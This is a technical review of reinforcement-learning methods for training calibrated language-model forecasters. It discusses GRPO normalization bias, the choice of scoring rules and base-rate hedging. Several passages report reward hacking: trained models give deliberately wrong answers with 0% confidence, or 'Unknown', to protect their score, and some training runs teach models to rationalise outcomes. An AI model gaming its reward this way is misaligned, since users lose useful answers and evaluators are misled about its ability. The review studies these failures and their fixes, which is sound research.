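Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect on a very simple model to rule out other causes. They simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of Yes answers. The model was a table of adjustable weights for choosing a forecast between 1% and 99% in each category, and the reward was the log score. After training with standard GRPO, the model forecast 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category with a true rate below 50%.

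They measured expected calibration error, which sorts forecasts into ten bins and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the share of events that happened. The error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. The first figure is about what would result if every forecast had drifted to 99%. With true rates spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the average rate is 75%, so the error would be 0.24.

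The second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, and results from experiments that used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to turn down genes in human cells. The model estimated the chance that turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity, and was tested on genes absent from training. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. RLOO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second model to predict the reward, had errors of 0.040 and 0.038. All four runs used the same proper reward, but only the run with the division became badly overconfident.

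A developer who monitored only accuracy, meaning the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, would have missed the damage. Accuracy was 75% with and without the division in the simulation, and 67% with it and 68% without it in the CRISPR task. Besides harming calibration, the division lowered the chance that a random Yes question in the simulation received a higher forecast than a random No question, from 0.82 to 0.75. Standard GRPO gave the same 99% forecast to categories with true rates of 55% and 95%, and no later correction can separate them.

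The CRISPR figure for standard GRPO probably overstates how overconfident a careful developer's released model would be. The model's score on validation questions began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the later point where the other algorithms did best, to see what it converged to. Stopping when the validation score peaked would have produced a less overconfident model.

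*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible answers. With true probabilities pₖ, the large-group target for outcome k becomes proportional to pₖ/(σₖ + ε), where σₖ is the spread of the rollouts' scores when k happens. The target equals the true distribution only if all the spreads are equal. Otherwise, the distortion may sharpen the forecast, flatten it or shift probability between outcomes. For example, three candidates might have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the scores vary half as much when the first candidate wins as when either of the others does, the target is 67%, 20% and 13%. If they vary twice as much, the target is 33%, 40% and 27%, which makes the second candidate the favorite.

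The proof covers a single update on fixed evidence. In the trained system, each rollout ran its own news searches, so rollouts in the same group often had different evidence, and Ye and colleagues couldn't predict from the theory which distortion would dominate. They therefore trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, with and without the division, under both the Brier and the log reward. The questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on events. The table shows the results after 39 training steps, using multi-class Brier scores, which range from 0 to 2.

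| | Brier reward, with division | Brier reward, no division | Log reward, with division | Log reward, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.779 | 0.687 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −2.005 | −1.515 | −2.127 | −1.542 |
| Invalid forecasts, out of 3,188 | 121 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

The division made both scores worse under both rewards, including the score that the model wasn't trained on. Under the Brier reward, the 121 invalid answers in the first column, each given the worst possible score of 2, account for roughly half of the gap in Brier scores. The comparison under the log reward is cleaner because invalid answers were rare in both runs, and the gap was just as large. The model trained with the log reward and the division had a Brier score of 0.779, worse than the untrained model's 0.731 and slightly worse than the 0.771 for spreading probability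 evenly over the options.

Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the top choice was right on forecasts that were valid in both runs. Most of the damage was to reliability, the calibration part of the Brier score, and the probabilities became too extreme. Overconfidence also appeared with a different model, longer lists of answers and an agent that did its own research.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, had already dropped the division when training a 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket questions. They argued that the division erases a natural asymmetry, in which an overconfident forecast usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%.

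Those shares are weaker evidence than a calibration error, because extreme forecasts are appropriate for some questions, such as a test question on whether London's highest temperature on a particular day would fall within a range of one degree Fahrenheit. The exact zeros are harder to defend. In one case, the model's reasoning described the probability that Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance as "almost zero", but its forecast was 0.000.

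The division is meant to keep updates at a steady size, and Turtel and colleagues warn that training becomes more sensitive to outliers without it, although the Brier score limits this because no single forecast can lose more than 1 point. They penalized gibberish, stray foreign-language text and missing explanations. With these penalties and 110,000 training questions, GRPO without the division reduced calibration error from the untrained model's 0.089 to 0.054, and the binary Brier score from 0.215 to 0.192.

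### KL penalties and clipping

A KL penalty toward the reference model also shifts the target, but only by a limited amount. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each report a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(expected reward/β). Suppose the reference model's forecasts are normally distributed around 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the evidence supports 80%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. The trained model's forecasts then center on 76% if β = 0.005 and on 79% if β = 0.001. The shift is larger when the reference model's forecasts vary less. With a standard deviation of only 5 points, β = 0.005 centers the trained model's forecasts on 70%.

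These values of β are realistic. Bereket and Leskovec used 0.001 in all their CRISPR runs, and the three algorithms without the division were still well calibrated. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues started at 0.005 but regularly reset the reference to the current model, so the penalty slowed the model's movement without tying it to its original forecasts. In their 2026 comparison of five scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues dropped the penalty, and Ye and colleagues also set it to zero. This evidence suggests that a small KL penalty is a minor problem compared with the division.

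PPO and GRPO clip updates to limit how much a rollout's probability can change while the model learns from one batch. Clipping also biases the update in principle, but Bereket and Leskovec found that it had almost no effect on calibration. In the simulation, even an extremely tight limit left the error at 0.239 with the division and 0.005 without it.

The other practice is to clip probabilities so that the log score stays finite. Before scoring, Turtel and colleagues raised any forecast below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowered any above 99.9% to 99.9%. The rule remains proper, though it is no longer strictly proper at the extremes, because someone who believes 0.05% gets the same score for reporting 0.05%, 0.1% or 0%. Ye and colleagues instead limited how low the score can go. They score an outcome that happens as if its forecast had been at least 0.1%, but a correct forecast of 100% still earns a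 perfect score. They prove that this rule is not proper. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who believes the chance is below about 0.27% gets the best expected score by reporting 0%.

The flaw is real but tiny. A forecaster can expect to gain at most 0.001 points of log score from it on such a question, while the division lowered the models' scores by about half a point in Ye and colleagues' experiment.

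### Noisy outcomes and damaged reasoning

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate, during American football games, the probability that the team with the ball would win. Rewarding each forecast by the game's actual result made calibration worse. They say this happened because a single result is a noisy target and training on it corrupts the model's written reasoning.

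Training on more questions averages out the noise in the reward, but it doesn't remove the bias that the division causes. A reward based on one outcome still favors the true probability on average, but only slightly compared with how much the reward varies. If the true probability is 70%, an honest report scores 0.01 better on average than a report of 80%, but on any one question it scores either 0.15 better or 0.05 worse. The standard deviation of this difference is 0.092, so it takes about 340 independent questions before the honest report's expected lead is twice its standard error.

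In football, the same final result determines the reward for every play in a game, so a thousand plays from ten games provide only ten independent results. This makes the noise worse than it would be if each forecast had its own independent result.

Training on the same questions repeatedly can also turn noise into overconfidence. Once the model has memorized a question's answer, a strictly proper rule gives the best score to a forecast of 0% or 100%. Turtel and colleagues found that repeated passes led to severe overfitting, so they showed the model each question only once, in chronological order.

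Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tried to measure the effect of noise directly. He took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage probability. In one condition, the model was rewarded for the exact number. In another, a random draw replaced the number with 100 at that probability and with 0 otherwise, as if an event had happened or not. A third condition rewarded only correct formatting. He ran the random condition twice with different draws. One run's result was closer to that of training on exact answers, and the other's was closer to that of training on formatting alone. Two runs can't establish a typical result, but they show that chance in the outcomes can determine whether a small model learns much.

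Both remedies replace the single outcome with a steadier target. Singh and colleagues rewarded closeness to an empirical win rate, the share of past teams in similar situations that went on to win. With this reward, their model matched the betting market's calibration when it gave its probability without reasoning first. Levy used the current prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions as the target.

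However, a fixed numerical target would remove the normalization bias as well as the noise. Dividing by the spread causes bias because σ₁ and σ₀ differ. With a fixed target, each question has only one spread, so dividing by it changes the size of the update but not the best report. Levy's version of GRPO included the division, so his better results with market prices could come from less noise, less bias or both. Separating the two effects would require training on single outcomes and on fixed targets, each with and without the division.

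A substitute target also has its own errors. If the true win rate is 70%, an estimate from 100 independent past games has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and training repeatedly on the same estimate doesn't average that error away. The estimate also can't reflect information missing from the description of the situation. Singh and colleagues found that a simple statistical table achieved the same Brier score as their trained model, and they attribute the market's small remaining advantage to live information from the game. Questions about a particular election or resignation rarely have hundreds of close precedents.

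Market prices are available for more kinds of events, but a model trained on them learns to imitate the market, including its mistakes. Levy reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched market prices more closely than Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model, but this is only indirect evidence that it forecasts better.

Training can also damage the model's reasoning. GRPO gives every word of a rollout the same advantage, so training reinforces bad reasoning when the forecast scores well by luck, which worried Chandak and colleagues. Xu et al. (2026) warn in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that rewards based on single outcomes can teach models to rationalize outcomes. The 2025 experiments by Turtel and colleagues suggest that removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't prevent such damage. Before they added penalties for gibberish, their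 model trained without the division made fewer extreme forecasts, but some of its reasoning switched between English and Chinese or broke off in the middle of words.

Singh and colleagues either leave out the reasoning or protect it with a gradient mask. The mask lets training change how the model states its final probability but not how it writes the reasoning before it. With the mask, the forecast still followed from the reasoning. However, the reward can no longer directly improve the model's reasoning.

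That drawback could be serious for a system that has to find its own evidence. Ye and colleagues trained the whole process, including the reasoning and the search queries, on single outcomes without the division. They then gave the articles found before and after training to other models without search tools. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both forecast better from the trained agent's articles, by 0.011 and 0.012 points of multi-class Brier score. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. But the agent also learned to find better evidence, using only the noisy reward that failed in the football experiment.

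## Do different proper rules produce different forecasters?

All strictly proper rules give the best expected score to the same report, but they penalize other reports by different amounts. Once a developer removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the sizes of these penalties determine how strongly each question affects the model. Two proper rules could therefore train different forecasters from the same model and data, at least if training stops before the model reaches the optimum.

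### Where each rule puts its weight

Suppose a town can spend $3,000 to protect a bridge from a flood that would cause $100,000 of damage. Protection is worthwhile only if the chance of a flood is above 3%. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 5% leads the town to waste its money, while a forecast of 2% is also wrong but still leads to the right decision. A forecasting error does harm only when the decision's threshold lies between the forecast and the true probability.

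Every well-behaved proper score for yes-or-no questions is a weighted sum of such losses over all thresholds c from 0 to 1. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces this result to work by Emir Shuford and colleagues in 1966. If w(c) is the weight on threshold c, someone who believes p and reports q has an expected cost of

∫ (c − p) · w(c) dc, taken from p to q.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the weights for the two most common rules. The Brier score has a constant weight of 2, which makes the integral (p − q)². The log score has a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1 and makes the integral the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Designers can choose any weights that give every interval of thresholds some weight, which is the condition for strict propriety that *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*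 (2026) credits to Mark Schervish.

Reporting 5% for an event with a 1% chance and reporting 54% for an event with a 50% chance are both errors of four percentage points. Each adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier score. Under the log score, the expected penalty is about 0.025 for the 5% report but only about 0.003 for the 54% report. Clipping forecasts reduces the log score's emphasis on extreme probabilities but doesn't remove it. If forecasts must lie between 0.1% and 99.9%, thresholds below 5% or above 95% still have 57% of the log score's weight, compared with 10% of the Brier score's.

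*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives similar rules from a model that withholds its answer when its confidence is below a user's threshold. The paper averages the model's reward over many possible thresholds. The result is the Brier score plus a point for a correct answer if the thresholds are spread evenly, and a form of the log score if they are concentrated near 0 and 1. A designer who picks a rule is therefore also guessing which decisions the forecasts will inform.

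The beta family offers a range of such guesses, with weight proportional to c^(α−1) · (1 − c)^(β−1), where the designer chooses α and β. Beta(1,1) is the Brier score up to a constant, and the log score is the limit as α and β approach zero. Beta(2,8) puts 98% of its weight below 50%, with a peak at 12.5%. Beta(8,8) puts about 97% between 25% and 75%.

The spherical score divides q, the probability given to what happened, by √(q² + (1 − q)²). Without the division, it would be the improper score that rewards someone for saying 5% about a die roll. The division makes it strictly proper and gives it nearly three times as much weight at 50% as at 0% or 100%.

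These formulas give the following weights. Multiplying a rule by a constant leaves it proper, so the weights can be compared only within a row. The last column divides the penalty for reporting 5% when the true probability is 1% by the penalty for reporting 54% when it is 50%.

| Rule | Weight at 5% | Weight at 20% | Weight at 50% | Weight at 80% | Relative cost of the 5% report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
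| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Log | 21 | 6.3 | 4 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Spherical | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.28 | 0.0007 | 9.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.00003 | 0.14 | 3.1 | 0.14 | about 0 |

The weight function also describes what happens in training. When a question's rollouts all give forecasts close to q and the true probability is p, the average pull toward a higher forecast is proportional to

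(p − q) · w(q).

The uncertain outcome makes this pull vary randomly, and that variation is also proportional to w(q). A different rule therefore can't make a single question more informative, but it changes how much that question counts compared with the others. Under Beta(8,8), the pull on a forecast near 20% is less than a twentieth of the pull on an equally wrong forecast near 50%.

The rules also favor different forecasts when a model is noisy. Suppose the true probability is 10%, and the model's forecast is five points above its average half the time and five points below it the other half. The best average is 10% under the Brier score but about 12% under the log score, because the log score penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount.

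### Five rewards for the same model

In their 2026 comparison, Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B separately with each of these five rules as the reward. Each run lasted 200 steps and used the same training questions and settings. They then sampled five forecasts from each model on every test question. The table gives the results, with binary Brier scores. The ranking column shows the chance that a random question that resolved Yes gets a higher forecast than a random question that resolved No.

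| Reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error | Ranking | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
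| Untrained model | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score by a statistically significant amount. Four of the trained models scored within 0.0032 of each other, which is small compared with their improvements of about 0.02 each.

Beta(8,8) did clearly worse, as its weight function would suggest. The rule hardly penalizes errors at low probabilities, which a good forecaster often has to give because only 27% of the training questions resolved Yes. The model trained with this rule had a calibration error close to the untrained model's.

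Training discouraged the errors that each model's own rule penalizes most. Yet when Turtel and colleagues scored every model under all five rules, only the models trained on the log and Brier rewards beat the others under their own rules. The Brier-trained model also had the best spherical and Beta(8,8) scores, and the log-trained model had the best Beta(2,8) score. The model trained on Beta(8,8) had the worst Beta(8,8) score of the five trained models. It seems to have learned less, rather than learned to avoid different errors.

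### Bias, information and noise

Models with nearly equal Brier scores can still make different kinds of errors. Turtel and colleagues looked for such differences using the bias-information-noise model, which one of them, Ville Satopää, had published with other colleagues in 2021. The model assumes that an event happens exactly when a hidden, normally distributed quantity is above some threshold, and that the forecaster sees a signal that partly tracks this quantity.

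- Bias is a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low.
- Information is how closely the signal tracks the hidden quantity.
- Noise is variation in the signal that has nothing to do with the hidden quantity.

Someone who reads the same articles twice and says 40% the first time and 60% the second makes noisy forecasts. Averaging several of their forecasts would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't correct forecasts that are always ten points too high. Murphy's reliability and resolution can be calculated directly from a forecaster's record, whereas these three components are estimates that depend on the model's assumptions.

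The next table shows how much each component contributed to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score. A negative number means the component got worse.

| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
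| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

The log and Brier rewards produced almost the same total improvement, about 10%. In both cases, most of it came from reducing bias, but the Brier-trained model gained more information and reduced noise less than the log-trained model did.

If this is right, the Brier-trained model should gain more from combining its forecasts, and it did. Taking the median of its five forecasts on each question improved its Brier score by 0.0038, compared with 0.0026 for the log-trained model. A user who can generate several forecasts per question might therefore prefer the Brier reward, while one who acts on a single forecast might prefer the log reward.

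The log score's heavy weight near 0 and 1 explains at most part of the lower noise. That weight penalizes scattered low forecasts heavily, but Beta(2,8) also puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and it reduced noise very little.

### What survives repetition

The main comparison had only one training run per reward, so chance could explain some of the differences. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each, and this time the log reward had the better average Brier score (0.1651 versus 0.1662). The three Brier-trained models scored between 0.1635 and 0.1682, a wider spread than the one separating the four best rewards in the main comparison. The main comparison therefore can't show which of those four is best. The Beta(8,8) result falls well outside the range of the Brier-trained models, so it is less likely to be due to chance, though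 it comes from a single run.

The log reward's advantage on its own score was more consistent. All three log-trained models had better log scores than all three Brier-trained models, averaging −0.513 compared with −0.524, though the closest pair differed by only 0.001. The log-trained models also had lower average calibration error, at 0.043 compared with 0.066, although one of them had a higher error than the best Brier-trained model.

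The difference in error structure also reappeared. Compared with the log reward, the Brier reward gained 2.5 percentage points more from information but 2.3 points less from noise and 1.2 points less from bias. Under the fitted model, each difference had a probability above 99.9% of being in the stated direction, but those probabilities depend on the model's assumptions. In the main comparison, the model's estimates of total improvement differed from the observed values by one to two percentage points, almost as much as the differences between the two rewards.

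Extra reasoning might also explain the Brier-trained model's information advantage. Average answer length varied more than sevenfold across the models, and the Brier-trained model's answers were 2.4 times as long as the log-trained model's. The models trained with the Brier and Beta(8,8) rewards had the two longest average answers and the two largest information gains. These rewards may have encouraged longer reasoning, in which case the extra length is part of their effect, or the length may have varied by chance between runs. Repeating the comparison with a fixed answer length would help separate the effect of the rule from that of the extra computation.

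Turtel and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every reward instead of tuning it for each. Multiplying a reward by ten leaves it strictly proper but can change how far the model moves at each step, depending on the optimizer. Beta(8,8) might have done better with larger steps or a longer run. The experiment shows how the rules perform under one shared set-up, which is useful to a developer who won't tune them, but not how well each could perform with its own settings.

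### Other comparisons of Brier and log rewards

Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, trained the same base model on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. It reported in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026) that the Brier reward made training more stable than the log reward, although it evaluated the finished model with a log-based score. Mantic suggested that training may have been more stable because the Brier score stays between 0 and 1, which makes the updates less variable.

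For example, suppose two rollouts forecast 1% and 2% for an event that happens. Their log rewards differ by 0.69, compared with 0.02 for rollouts that forecast 50% and 51% on another question that resolves Yes. The first question therefore has as much influence as about 35 questions like the second under the log score, and as much as about two under the Brier score.

Mantic's explanation is plausible, but its post gives no figures for the comparison, and Turtel and colleagues found that their log-trained models did at least as well as their Brier-trained ones. They clipped extreme forecasts, which limits the worst log score to −6.9. This may have helped the log-trained models, but it would not affect forecasts of 1% and 2%.

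In their experiments on GRPO's division, Ye and colleagues trained some models with the Brier reward and others with the log reward. Without the division, the Brier-trained model did better by only 0.014 points of multi-class Brier score and 0.027 points of log score. The log-trained model gave ten more invalid forecasts, which received the worst possible scores and account for more than half of the log-score gap. The remaining differences are far smaller than the damage from the division, so a developer should fix the algorithm first.

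The choice of rule can matter much more when the model also chooses the answer that it attaches a probability to. Damani and colleagues showed that adding a log score to a reward for correct answers can make a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence the best choice. They tested this with a game in which the model saw up to five draws from a five-option lottery and had to predict the next one. With the Brier reward, it was right 34% of the time. With the log reward, it almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but useless. This did not happen on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several sources. There, the log reward produced 59.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier reward.

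*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* shows that both the choice of scoring rule and its weight relative to the reward for a correct answer matter. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on hard mathematics questions stopped answering correctly when the log score had the same weight as the reward for a correct answer, or when the Brier score had twice that weight. Reducing the log score's weight to about a fifth restored normal accuracy. This doesn't apply to ordinary forecasting questions, where the model can't change the event it forecasts.

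The same paper has the most direct test of whether weight functions shape a model's errors. It compared a series of rewards, under all of which the optimal strategy is to give the best available answer and report honest confidence in it. At one end of the series, the weight falls as confidence rises, which penalizes overconfidence less than underconfidence. The weight rises with confidence at the other end, so overconfidence is penalized more. Across three small models and four sets of questions, the models mostly became less overconfident as the rewards shifted toward penalizing overconfidence more. The one exception was a model that often broke the required answer format.

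This pattern is stronger evidence that shape matters than a comparison of two rules would be, because theory predicted the order of the rewards in advance. But the tasks were factual and mathematical questions, and nobody has published the same test on forecasts of real events. The rewards also affected accuracy, which the theory didn't predict. On the easiest of the hard mathematics questions, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 51% correctly with the Brier reward but only 33% with the reward at the underconfident end, even though both rewards favor the answer most likely to be correct.

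## When do trained forecasters fall back on base rates?

Under every strictly proper rule, a forecaster who knows nothing about a particular question does best to report the base rate. A trained model whose forecasts cluster near the base rate may therefore be forecasting as well as it can, or it may be failing to use evidence it has.

Suppose 28.5% of comparable questions resolve Yes, and a forecaster finds a news article of a type that is twice as likely to appear before a Yes as before a No. The article doubles the odds of Yes from 0.40 to 0.80, so the best forecast is 44%. If Yes and No were equally common, the best forecast would be 67%. Moving from 67% to 44% is honest shrinkage, because it combines the evidence with the base rate. Reporting 36% is hedging, and it worsens the expected Brier score by 0.007. Ignoring the article and staying at 28.5% worsens it by 0.025.

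Hedging slightly toward the base rate barely worsens a forecaster's Brier score. If honest reports would beat a constant base-rate forecast by v points of Brier score, moving every report a fraction h of the way to the base rate worsens the score by h² · v. A forecaster that moves a tenth of the way keeps 99% of its lead, and one that moves halfway keeps three quarters. Because a Brier reward penalizes small hedges so lightly, a short training run may leave some hedging in place.

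### What a constant forecast earns

A model's score means little without the score a constant forecast would get on the same questions. The table compares the two for three experiments that used a Brier reward. In the first two, the comparison model is the same model before training. In the third, it is a model that Damani and colleagues trained only to give right answers, and its Brier score is computed from its stated confidence in those answers.

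| Experiment | Score | Constant forecast | Comparison model | Trained with Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, news questions | Brier (lower is better) | 0.204 | 0.186 | 0.165 |
| Mantic, in its post for Thinking Machines | Baseline (higher is better) | 22.3 | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Brier (lower is better) | 0.235 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

The size of an improvement depends on the benchmark. Training increased GPT-OSS-120B's lead by a third over a forecast of 50% on every question, which scores 0.25. Its lead over a constant forecast of 28.5%, the share of Yes answers in the test set, more than doubled, from 0.018 to 0.039. That constant forecast scores 0.204, and an operator could match its score without knowing the test outcomes by always forecasting 27%, the share of Yes answers in the training set.

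Mantic's constant forecast was 18.8%, the share of equivalent questions that had resolved Yes in the previous quarter's tournament. It earned more than half as many points as the untrained model. Training raised the model's lead over the constant forecast from 16.3 points to 23.5. A model with less evidence has less room to improve on the base rate. When Mantic trained the model without its prepared research and forecasting tools, the score rose by 3 points instead of 7.

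The HotpotQA comparison model was itself close to a constant forecaster, but its confidence was too high. It answered 63% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what a model with that accuracy would get by reporting 100% confidence every time. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier reward improved the score by 0.16, but a model that always reported its average accuracy would have improved it by about 0.135.

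### Calibration and changing base rates

A forecaster can ignore the evidence and still have a low calibration error, because a constant forecast only has to match the overall share of Yes answers. On the test questions used by Turtel and colleagues, a constant forecast of 27% would have had a calibration error of 0.015, while none of their trained models, including the repeated runs, got below 0.031. Such a forecaster can be detected with the ranking measure, on which any constant forecast scores 0.5. The models trained with the log and Brier rewards averaged 0.74 over three runs each.

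Well-calibrated forecasts can still differ substantially in resolution. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compared several ways of estimating whether a language model's answer is correct. After recalibration had brought every method's reliability term close to zero, their Brier scores still ranged from 0.09 to 0.15, with lower scores for methods with higher resolution.

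Low resolution doesn't show whether a forecaster lacked evidence or failed to use it. To find out, an evaluator can give the same evidence to another forecaster and see whether that forecaster does better. Ye and colleagues' experiment with shared articles was such a test and showed that the untrained model had failed to use some of the information in them.

A forecaster that relies on the base rate also depends on the base rate staying the same. Mantic's constant forecast scored 22.3 points, which implies that about 22.6% of the test questions resolved Yes, compared with 18.8% in the previous quarter. It scored only about 0.6 points less than a constant forecast of 22.6% would have. A larger shift can do much more damage, even to a forecaster that uses evidence well. If the base rate in the news-article example falls from 28.5% to 10%, the article justifies a forecast of 18%, not 44%. A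 model that still forecasts 44% has an expected Brier score 0.068 worse than if it forecast 18%.

If the base rate changes but the evidence is still as likely under each outcome as before, each forecast can be corrected by multiplying its odds by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones.

Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA questions after removing one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two thirds of them. The test questions kept both paragraphs. A model that had simply learned its average success rate in training would probably have been underconfident on the test, but the calibration error was only 0.03, so the model had apparently learned to adjust its confidence to the evidence. On six other sets of questions, its average calibration error was 0.21, although its confidence separated right from wrong answers almost as well as before (0.68 compared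 with 0.69). This is what one would expect if the model's confidence still reflected which of its answers were better but did not match the overall difficulty of the new questions.

### When the model also chooses the answer

In open-ended forecasting, a model can also protect its score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. To prevent this, Damani and colleagues designed a reward that gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score. Their proof shows how large the reward for correctness has to be.

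Let λ be the number of points for a correct answer. Let L(q, 1) be the penalty for stating confidence q in an answer that turns out right, and L(q, 0) the penalty if it turns out wrong. A model that gives an answer with probability p of being right, and honestly says so, has an expected reward of

W(p) = λp − p · L(p, 1) − (1 − p) · L(p, 0).

The model has a reason to prefer better answers only if W rises with p. Its slope is

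λ − [L(p, 1) − L(p, 0)],

because under a proper rule, a tiny change in an honest report has no first-order effect on the expected penalty. The reward for correctness must therefore be at least as large as the biggest possible value of L(p, 1) − L(p, 0). For the Brier score this difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1. One point is exactly enough. With half a point, an honest 40% guess would earn −0.04 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

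For the log score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite reward for correctness is enough. If a correct answer earns one point, a guess must have about a 65% chance of being right to beat a deliberately wrong answer. With five points, the threshold falls to about 1.8%. These thresholds are consistent with the earlier mathematics experiment, in which cutting the log score's weight to about a fifth restored normal accuracy. If confidence is clipped so that it can't go below 0.1%, seven points are enough.

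One point is barely enough for the Brier score, because the slope of W is then 2p, which is zero at p = 0. A model therefore gains little from choosing a slightly likelier answer when every answer is unlikely. When Chandak and colleagues used this reward to train OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, on open-ended news questions, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. The share fell to about 4% when they added a second point for a correct answer.

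The first reward gives the model little reason to guess on hard questions. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, reported with 5% confidence, earns only 0.0025 on average, compared with 0 for "Unknown". It loses 0.0025 in 19 cases out of 20 and gains 0.0975 in the other. Training therefore usually reinforces "Unknown", and only the rare correct guess reinforces guessing. The extra point raises the guess's average reward to 0.05 + 0.0025 = 0.0525, which is 21 times as much.

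Overconfidence makes the retreat more attractive still. If a guess has probability c of being right and the model states confidence q, the first reward averages

c² − (q − c)².

The expected score is negative whenever the stated confidence is more than twice the true chance. A model that claims 15% for a 5% guess would do better to answer "Unknown". OpenForecaster's starting model averaged −0.009 on this score on the validation questions, so it would have done better by answering "Unknown" every time. It could also have improved by keeping its guesses and lowering its confidence, but switching to "Unknown" is an easy first step and can be hard to reverse. If all eight rollouts on a question answer "Unknown" with 0% confidence, they get equal rewards and the question provides no training signal.

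With the extra point, the average reward becomes

c + c² − (q − c)².

The added c doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so q = c is still the best report and the penalty for any misreport doesn't change. A guess with a 5% chance of being right now scores better on average than "Unknown", even if the model states up to about 28% confidence in it. The model can therefore keep guessing while it learns to be less confident.

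Chandak and colleagues found that the combined reward improved accuracy over the Brier reward alone, with an equal Brier score on their 207 validation questions. The equal scores are unsurprising, because replacing "Unknown" with a guess in 36% of samples would improve the average score by only about 0.001 if each guess had a 5% chance of being right. A leaderboard using this score would therefore hardly distinguish a model that guesses from one that answers "Unknown".

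Low-confidence guesses still have some use. For example, when the trained model was asked when New York City's election board would certify the Democratic mayoral primary, it found no date in its articles and guessed August 15 with 20% confidence. The correct date was July 15. A user can't recover a guess like this if the model never makes it, but a user who doesn't want such guesses can set a confidence threshold and replace any answer below it with "I do not know", as Chandak and colleagues suggest.

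### Do language models hedge toward 50%?

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, argue that language models hedge toward 50%, for instance by reporting 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%. They suspect that training on human ratings causes this. Their remedy is Platt scaling, which multiplies the logarithm of a forecast's odds by a constant and can also add one:

ln(q′/(1 − q′)) = a · ln(q/(1 − q)) + b.

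They set a = √3 and b = 0, which moves 60% to 67%, 85% to 95% and 30% to 19%. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and public datasets, this improved their system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

The improvement is weaker evidence of hedging by individual models than it seems. The correction was applied to the average of ten forecasts, and averaging pulls forecasts toward the middle when the forecasters have different information. Combined human forecasts have the same problem. Alur and colleagues found that the median forecast of superforecasters improved most with a multiplier of 1.72, close to √3.

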